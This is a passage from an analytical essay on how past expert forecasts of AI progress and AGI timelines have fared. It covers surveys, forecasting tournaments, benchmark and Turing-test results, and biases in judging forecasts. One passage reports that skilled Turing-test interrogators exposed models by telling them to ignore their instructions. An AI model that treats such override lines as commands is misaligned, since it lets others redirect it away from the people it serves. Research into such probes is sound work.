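Nobody can yet check most of these dates, but AI Impacts also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, the essayist Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts for 32 of these milestones with what had happened and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right".

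The experts' median forecasts put eleven milestones in 2023 or earlier. By Alexander's grading, AI had reached five of them within about a year of the forecast, including writing a good high school history essay in the predicted year, and had not yet reached the other six. It had also reached six milestones that were forecast for later, so the errors were balanced. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% confidence intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

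Alexander's opinion changed when he looked at the 2022 survey, which asked mostly different people the same questions. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the experts expected and none later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had happened before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted this would happen in 2027. Perhaps they thought a question about something already done must be a trick. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

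Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, whatever the current date. If researchers always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and it happens in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if researchers had kept giving the same number of years. The experts were also poor at judging which tasks would come first. In 2022 the correlation between the expected order and the actual order was 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

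The forecasts also support this explanation. In the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 median dates fell exactly ten years after the survey. In the 2022 survey, 16 fell exactly five years after and another six exactly ten years after. All six milestones that AI reached early in the first comparison had a median date of 2026. Their dates look more like round numbers than estimates of when anyone would solve those problems.

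The grading is uncertain too, as Alexander admits. Two of the six early successes, speech transcription and building a three-dimensional model from a video, count as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in the one for 2022. Without them, four milestones arrived early and six late, which would make the 2016 experts slightly too optimistic.

The "just right" verdict also came before anyone could properly test the long forecasts. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to take until 2051 to match the best students in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The 2016 forecast was about 26 years too late. The researchers surveyed in 2022, who did badly on the easier milestones,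 were much closer with a forecast of 2027.

Skilled forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

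The Institute's panel has continued to be surprised. Its experts forecast that AI would score 14% on a hard coding benchmark, and it scored 33%. In April 2026 the panel began forecasting a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the best model completes 80% of the time. It stood at an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

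Recent errors have therefore mostly been underestimates of how well AI would do at language, mathematics and programming. This is a good reason to suspect that experts' dates for AGI are also too late, but the evidence is uneven. In 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best human by about 2021, which was too early. Companies also work hard to raise scores on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, so these subjects are an unusually favourable sample of what AGI would have to do.

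### Who answers, and how much they have thought about it

About a fifth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2016 replied, and the rate has fallen with each survey since. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, to prevent this, the 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. She also reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that response rates near 10% are normal for surveys with such long invitation lists.

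Some bias remains, and at least part of it makes AI look further away. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would have given an earlier date. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. Those researchers see new systems first, and the heads of their companies have publicly forecast dates much earlier than 2042. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

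A bigger weakness is that few respondents are forecasters. They are experts in subjects like image recognition or robot arms, and before the survey many had probably never tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 2023 only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents' answers to different versions of the same question are also often inconsistent. In 2016 one group was asked when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, and said about 2020. Another group was asked for the chance of this by 2026, and also said 50%.

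Better forecasters would help only to a limited extent. Superforecasters have the forecasting skill that most AI researchers lack, but their forecasts about the mathematics olympiad were worse than the experts'. Experts also disagree widely with each other. The same review reports that in 2025 the Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

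Grace says her respondents' forecasts are rough and not very reliable. She defends collecting them partly because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. A survey can disprove that claim even if all the forecast dates turn out to be wrong.

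## Whether human-level AI has arrived by late 2026

In 2026 several prominent people announced that AGI already exists, which would mean that everyone who put it decades or centuries away was wrong. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, the blogger treeofwoe quoted two of the earliest announcements. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "AGI is here, now", and a comment in *Nature* concluded that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

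Human-level AI usually means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and nobody has shown that AI meeting this definition has arrived. The best systems of late 2026 have done mathematics that no person had managed, but they are unreliable on long jobs and learn little from doing them.

The *Nature* comment makes the most careful argument that human-level AI has arrived. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and assumes that people have it. No individual can do everything, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. But most people who start an unfamiliar job are competent at it a few months later, because they remember what they learned. This ability is a large part of what makes human intelligence general, and Karpathy found it missing from AI agents in 2025.

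### What the definitions require

Few definitions of AGI include conditions that an outsider could check. Two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, do include them, one about a "weakly general" system and one about a "general" one.

| Definition | What a system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short Turing test | Pass for a person in a few minutes of text chat | Met, with coaching |
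| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in SAT mathematics and learn a difficult video game | Open |
| Metaculus, "general" | Pass a two-hour hostile Turing test, broad exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car | Not met |
| Cognitive-ability score | Match a well-educated adult in ten kinds of mental ability | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Learning efficiency | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Shown only in one family of games |
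| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Full automation of labour | Do every job better and more cheaply than people | Not met |

AI systems had met the pronoun and SAT conditions of the "weakly general" question separately by 2023. But the question requires one system to meet all four conditions, and in July 2026 the forecasters' median date was still August 2028. The delay may be partly because nobody has much reason to run the tests. The Turing-test condition refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ended in 2019.

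The "general" question is harder mainly because it requires a robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The robot hands that Brooks describes are nowhere near able to do that. The forecasters' median date was October 2032. Someone who thinks AGI need not include manual skill could reasonably ignore this condition, but would then have to accept an earlier date.

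OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. Much paid work is physical, so a system that did all office work perfectly might still fall short. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded that the public evidence about Astra did not show superiority at most economically valuable work, and noted that OpenAI had not officially declared AGI. Brockman had welcomed people to "the AGI era", a claim about how they will look back on the period.

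Full automation of labour is the strictest standard, and clearly nobody has met it. It is also a poor proxy for AGI, because the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI should be at least as hard to achieve.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace arguments over what AGI means with a measurement. They scored AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, with each worth 10% of the total. A system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

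GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with a zero there can't get above 90% overall, however much it improves elsewhere, so the date a model reaches 100% depends on when someone solves that problem rather than on the average rate of progress. At the average rate over the 29 months between the two releases, a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging claims about AGI, the score has a great advantage over most definitions because psychologists settled its list of abilities before the argument about AI began. Nobody can therefore drop an ability after seeing that a favoured system lacks it. However, the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. A system could score 100% and still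 be unable to complete a project alone, an ability OpenAI's charter would require.

### Astra and the games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them.

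In the spring of 2026, AI models could hardly play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves.

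With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but OpenAI's previous model solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

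OpenAI has a point, because a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between different companies' models. The full results suggest that the two harnesses measure rather different things. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored at least 96.7% no matter how much reasoning the testers allowed it. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. Much of the difference is probably in how well Astra writes notes for itself.

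OpenAI presented the 99.9% as reaching the test's ceiling. Many reports compared it with the previous model's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted to making the same mistake and gave the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement for one generation of models.

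With OpenAI's features, Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and conceded that it no longer did. But the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay people for more than 1,400 attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rates, so Astra would not obviously satisfy a definition that requires machines to cost less than workers.

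ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and a definite end. Learning them quickly is good evidence of one ability that AGI needs, but it doesn't show that a system could learn to run a hospital ward, where the rules change and nobody can start over.

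### Long tasks, and who chooses the problem

METR's measurements of task length come closer to real work, though nearly all its tasks involve software. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so they could not show how much better the newest models were.

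Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee. For an 80% success rate, the limit was tasks of about three hours. Extending METR's fitted curve through these two points to a 99% success rate gives a limit of about four minutes. That is an extrapolation, and skilled people don't succeed 99% of the time on long tasks either, but it shows how quickly the limit falls when a job leaves little room for error. This is consistent with Etzioni's complaint about unreliable agents.

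Sequoia based its announcement that agents were "functionally AGI" partly on METR's trend. Yet the firm projected that agents were still two years from reliably completing a full day of an expert's work, which it expected by 2028. It expected them to complete a century of such work by 2037.

The strongest evidence for very advanced AI now comes from mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Anthropic's Claude in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it.

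The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had thought it unlikely that AI would solve any of them by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still lists the problem as open because peer review takes far longer than a computer check. No definition of human-level AI based on what an educated adult can do requires mathematics anywhere near this level.

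People remained involved, however. In another November result, on a long-standing obstacle in particle physics, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof. VentureBeat concluded that people still set the agenda and have to interpret the results. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program can check a proof. No program can check the 83-page theory of quantum gravity that a physicist at OpenAI wrote with Astra in November, and other physicists are disputing it.

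One system can be far above human level in one field and well below it in another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework by Morris and colleagues that grades AI separately on depth (how well it does a task) and breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 is a great gain in depth, but the disagreement about AGI is mostly about breadth.

### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

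In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, on terms they wrote down in advance. Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a machine would have to communicate at least as competently as a person to pass. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview a computer and three people by text for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. Candidates may invent a life story, but the human candidates may not use AI. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

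The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a computer were so humanlike that the judges ranked all four candidates at random, it would still have only an even chance of finishing in the top two, apart from ties. A session includes at least three of these trials. The bet was carefully written, but its rules don't say how many trials the computer has to pass, which leaves room for an argument. With even odds in each of three trials, the computer would have a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three but a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least one.

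The best recent experiment is much less demanding. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the person. After five minutes, they picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. In a second experiment, with 15-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 59% of the time. These results depended on telling the models to play a shy young person who used slang. When GPT-4.5 had only a brief instruction to seem human, people picked it 36% of the time.

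The rules of the bet don't forbid coaching, so the models could still use slang. The length of the chats is a bigger obstacle. A judge who split 15 minutes equally between two chats would spend seven and a half minutes on each, whereas the bet allows two hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short chats can't expose weaknesses such as a failure to stay coherent for long. The committee that runs the bet could also choose expert judges. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, and an expert would try both.

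*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit, and interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. In Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, interrogators were right only 16 times out of 37. The machine failed badly by Turing's own standard, which compares the two games. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the instructions were different too, so the result can't show that interrogators would identify a 2026 model in longer games.

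None of this settles the bet. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on Metaculus, has stood at an 85% chance that Kurzweil wins. That seems reasonable, given how much models have improved and that he has three years left, but a company would also have to want to train and enter a machine that lies about what it is.

A win for Kurzweil would not necessarily mean that AGI had arrived, although under the rules a pass counts as proof of human-level intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, only about 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Most interrogators made small talk, and not knowing something was one of the best clues that a candidate was human, so a machine that knew more than any person would have to hide it to pass. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly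 measures "humanlikeness".

Turing made two forecasts. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction and not the pass mark, though people have often used it as one. GPT-4.5 comfortably fulfilled the prediction, about 25 years late. In 1952 Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test. Whether that was far too pessimistic depends on which version of the test he had in mind.

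### When raising the bar is fair

People who believe AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of raising the standard after machines meet it. In TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, the investor Marc Andreessen complains that ChatGPT easily passed the Turing test, the standard for some sixty years, and society hardly noticed. His complaint is fair against anyone who once accepted the test and silently dropped it when machines began to do well.

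Many researchers never accepted the Turing test, and objections to it were made long before any machine could pass, so they are hardly an excuse invented afterwards. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that pursuing the test as a goal was harmful to AI, an objection Marcus cites in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Ng points out that the Loebner Prize showed that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

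It is also fair to set a harder test when a machine passes the old one but lacks the ability it was supposed to detect. Hofstadter had predicted that only a generally intelligent program could win at chess, but it would have been absurd to call Deep Blue generally intelligent because it won. He had also misjudged how hard chess was for machines. Someone who discards a bad test should also admit that the forecast failed, and be a little less confident about the next one.

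Brooks came closer to evasion when he judged conversational agents by a stricter standard than the one in his 2018 entry. Etzioni may soon face a similar choice. He said in 2020 that passing a full Turing test would mean human-level AI had already arrived, so if a computer wins Kurzweil's bet, he will have to accept that it has arrived or explain why he changed his mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sensibly allows people to revise a criterion as long as they declare the revision. Similarly, the bet's rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intention.

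ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as models improved, and plans to do so again. It announces each change, but a foundation that always has a harder test in preparation could keep saying forever that AGI has not arrived. François Chollet, who created the series, has set a stopping point by saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. If physical tasks count, AGI had not arrived by that standard in late 2026, because folding laundry in a stranger's house was still such a task.

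People can also lower the bar for human-level AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the meaning of the term "has slipped", and Ng has made a similar complaint about businesses. Sequoia wrote that "while the definition is elusive, the reality is not", a claim that no evidence could contradict. Kurzweil, by contrast, refused to claim victory when the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test, although the result might have won him the bet.

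Ng has at least said in advance what would change his mind. He published his test of several days' remote work in January 2026, before Astra existed, and wrote that it would be good if every AI system failed it, because that would deflate the hype. But he did not specify how many jobs a system must learn or how many judges it must satisfy, so if a system learned call-centre work in two days but failed at bookkeeping, both sides would claim to be right.

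## How to score a forecast of a distant date

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that AGI exists, so events have not yet proved anyone wrong for calling it distant, but some of these forecasts have held up much worse than others. In the table, "strained" means that the date is still ahead but later events have undercut the forecaster's reasons. "Open" means that little yet counts against the forecast, and "untestable" means that the wording is too loose for any event to settle it. A forecast would be "refuted" if what it predicted had arrived before the stated date, but none of the nine has been.

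| Forecaster | What was supposed to be distant | Date or range | Reasoning | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Kurzweil's singularity, with machines far beyond human intelligence | Not by 2045, perhaps not by 2100 | Software needs a science of the mind, which gets harder as it advances | Strained |
| Hanson, from 2012 | Human level in most subfields of AI | Two to four centuries, later a median of about 2150 | Experts' estimates of past progress | Strained |
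| Ng, 2015 | AI that turns evil | Maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands, "I don't know" | Machines need very different algorithms | Untestable |
| Etzioni's respondents, 2016 | Superintelligence as Bostrom defined it | 67.5% said more than 25 years, 25% never | Not asked | Open |
| White House, 2016 | General AI, roughly AGI | Not for at least decades, very unlikely by 2036 | Each narrow application needed its own methods | Strained |
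| Brooks, 2018 | AGI with all human abilities, including driving | Median of 2200, then 2300 | Little of it existed even in laboratories | Open for robots, strained for mental work |
| Hofstadter, before 2023 | A machine anywhere near a human mind | Hundreds of years | Thought needs an organisation as complicated as the mind's | Strained, given up in 2023 |
| Hinton, 2015 | Human-level AI | No sooner than 2070 | Artificial networks were inferior to the brain | Strained, given up in 2023 |
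| Bengio, before 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | Networks could not reason step by step | Strained, given up in 2023 |

Most of these forecasters named something that machines lacked and assumed it would take a very long time to get. They were usually right that machines lacked it. Some, like Bengio, were wrong about how long it would take, while Allen was wrong about whether machines needed it at all. Hardly anyone said how likely an early arrival was. Hanson was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and the White House called it "very unlikely" within twenty, but neither gave a numerical probability.

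The nine forecasts differ most in their subject, and only six concern human-level AI. If AGI arrived in 2030, Allen and most of Etzioni's respondents could still be right, because Allen's forecast was about a singularity and theirs was about superintelligence, either of which might take much longer. Ng could defend his forecast by saying that the machines had not turned evil.

### What eleven years without AGI show

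The sceptics correctly expected that AGI would not arrive between 2015 and 2026. How much credit they deserve depends on how likely everyone else thought it was to arrive in that period.

Suppose two people in 2015 each thought that AGI had a constant yearly chance of arriving. The sceptic's median was 200 years away, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.35%. The other person's median was 30 years away, which implies about 2.3%. If the median is *M* years away, the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every *M* years, so after *t* years it is 0.5^(*t*/*M*).

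For the eleven years to 2026, the sceptic's forecast implied a probability of 0.96 for what happened, and the other person's implied 0.78. The ratio is only 1.24 to 1, so someone who found the two equally believable in 2015 should now lean towards the sceptic by about 55% to 45%.

If AGI arrived in 2030, the evidence would favour the shorter forecast by about 5 to 1, because the sceptic gave that year a chance of about 0.33% and the other person about 1.6%. AGI's absence would not favour the sceptic that strongly until about 2097.

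More confidence would hardly have helped the sceptic. If someone was certain in 2015 that AGI could not arrive before 2100, its absence so far favours that forecast by only 1.29 to 1, and its arrival in 2030 would refute the forecast.

The absence of AGI counts much more heavily against people who expected it very soon. A person with a median of five years in 2015 gave only a 22% chance of no AGI by 2026, so its absence favours the sceptic's forecast over that one by more than 4 to 1. But few of the sceptics' critics expected AGI that soon. Russell, for example, spoke of 70 or 80 years. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of 45 years for HLMI, and ten years without it is only weak evidence for a median of 200 years over one of 45.

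A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since most people who expect AGI think it becomes more likely as research advances. A rising chance shrinks the sceptic's advantage further, because someone who put most of the probability in the 2030s and 2040s has even less reason to be surprised that AGI hadn't arrived by 2026.

### Evidence that comes before the date

Years passing without AGI are weak evidence, so most of the evidence has to come from narrower milestones. In 2016, researchers' median date for AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition was 2051, and it happened in 2025. On the constant-chance model, a median of 2051 implies about a 16% chance of this happening within nine years, while a median of 2026 implies 46%. The result favours the shorter forecast by nearly 3 to 1, far more than eleven years without AGI favoured the sceptic.

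Three independent results of that strength would favour it by more than 20 to 1, but results are seldom independent. The same models that solve mathematics problems also write programs, so success at both may have a single cause and should count for less than two independent results.

A milestone also has to be relevant to the forecast it is supposed to test. Someone could have expected machines to win mathematics contests by 2025 and still predicted AGI in 2300, so those wins would not count against their forecast. It therefore helps when forecasters say beforehand which milestones would change their minds, as Etzioni did with his canaries. Ng did something similar unintentionally when he cited poor machine translation as evidence that human-level AI needed different algorithms.

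The reasoning behind a date can also fail long before the date comes. Allen's claim that a science of the mind had to come first could be refuted from the day he published it. Its failure removes his reason for ruling out a singularity by 2045, but it doesn't show that one will happen by then. A reader who relied on the claim should go back to whatever they would have believed without it. Similarly, language processing advanced far faster than the rates from Hanson's respondents implied, which counts against his method. His estimate of 2150 might still turn out about right because of something the method left out, such as the shrinking population he now expects.

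Scoring a forecaster, rather than a single forecast, takes many predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't.

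Nobody can compute either score for Ng, who made one imprecise forecast. Brooks made dozens, but he gave dates without probabilities, so his record shows how often he was right but not whether his confidence matched his accuracy. The survey respondents gave probabilities, which is a good reason to take their errors seriously.

Forecasts over decades can be scored if somebody keeps a record of them. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from experts in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change. The last of these forecasts ran until 2022. Specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly and from known causes, to give the experts a fair chance. AGI is harder to forecast because it would be unprecedented and nobody agrees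 on what will cause it.

### Judging with the result already known

Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2026 knows what language models became, which makes it hard to be fair to forecasters who did not. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

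He gave students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students, split into four groups, also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four read a false one.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons in the experiment, students gave an outcome a higher chance when they believed it had happened, and on average its odds roughly doubled.

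The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

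FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists two failed replications of the hindsight effect, one of them from 2025, and one successful replication from 2021. The exact size of the effect found in 1975 is therefore unreliable, but hindsight is still a real danger for anyone looking back at AI.

Hindsight is most likely to distort our judgment of Allen's article. In 2011 the success of Google's early translation service was one piece of evidence among many, and decades of narrow, brittle programs suggested he was right, though by 2026 that success looks like an obvious sign that he was wrong. Suppose a fair observer in 2011 would have given a 20% chance that learning from data would take AI as far as it has. If hindsight doubles the odds, that becomes 33%, so critics today may think the outcome was rather more foreseeable than it was. Even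 after correcting for this, Allen can be criticized for treating the matter as settled, because a 20% chance is too large to ignore.

A dated record of a forecast is more reliable than the forecaster's memory of it. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. In 2023 Hinton remembered a slightly shorter estimate than the one recorded in 2015. Ordinary forgetting could explain the difference, but it is in the direction that hindsight bias would produce.

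People also judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly what the odds were. This is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguished it from hindsight bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling their subjects the odds. They described a 55-year-old man whose doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When asked, students agreed that the result should not count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

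The White House report will probably be judged by what happens rather than by the evidence behind it. It called general AI very unlikely before October 2036. Suppose that meant an 8% chance. If general AI arrives in 2035, people will call the officials blind, and if it doesn't, they will call them sensible. But an event with an 8% chance happens about one time in twelve, even when the forecast was sound. It is fairer to judge the officials by the evidence they had. Their own report cited the poor record of long-range technology forecasts and a survey in which researchers gave much shorter estimates. On that evidence, "very unlikely" was too confident, whether or not general AI arrives before the date.

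Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when nobody can tell what the decision-maker knew. That exception hardly applies to the White House, which published its reasons.

### Excuses for a failed forecast

Tetlock also collected the excuses experts gave when they were wrong. Many said they had nearly been right. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, that the conditions they had assumed did not hold, or that an outside shock had disrupted events. Some pointed out that unlikely things happen, and some decided that politics was too chaotic for anyone to predict. A few said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. According to Collins, forecasters who had started out confident ended up sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

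If AGI arrived in 2035, Hanson would have to explain his median of 2150. He could say that nobody foresaw large neural networks, or that he had never called an early arrival impossible. He could also say that he had extrapolated the rates of progress at the time and the rates changed. That excuse would be partly fair, because he had warned that such a change would make past experience a poor guide. It would be stronger if he had also said how likely the change was.

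Any of these excuses may be true in a particular case, so the best check is whether the person making it would accept it from an opponent. Tetlock's experts often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none said this of a rival's. Someone who excuses Hanson because the tools changed should be ready to excuse Kurzweil in 2045 if a war or a chip shortage has delayed the singularity.

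Excuses let people keep their opinions. Tetlock used the odds his experts had stated to calculate how far they should have shifted their opinions after a surprise. Those who drew on many different ideas moved 59% of that distance, while those who applied one big idea to everything moved 19%, and in some exercises moved the wrong way. Bengio was unusual by comparison, because when he changed his mind in 2023 he probably moved further than the evidence required.

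### Which forecasts people remember

The nine cases are not a fair sample of sceptics, because people remember a remark like Ng's about Mars more readily than answers to a poll. Most researchers who expected a long wait were closer to the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll than to Ng, so we would learn little about their forecasts if his failed.

People who tell the story as a lesson about sceptics pay less attention to the optimists who were wrong in the same period. In July 2020 Elon Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. It wasn't, and few accounts of the sceptics' mistakes mention his forecast. Simon and Minsky are still famous for their failed optimism largely because doubters have found them useful as examples, just as people worried about AI have found Ng useful.

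A forecast that AGI will arrive within ten years can be proved wrong in ten years, but a forecast of AGI in 2300 can be proved wrong before then only if AGI comes early. Until AGI arrives, a list of failed forecasts will therefore consist almost entirely of optimistic ones. When it arrives, the list will also include the forecasts that had ruled it out for another century.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

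Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study as many forecasts as possible rather than only the famous ones. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates were scattered so widely that gaps of fifty years were common. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 21 of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else.

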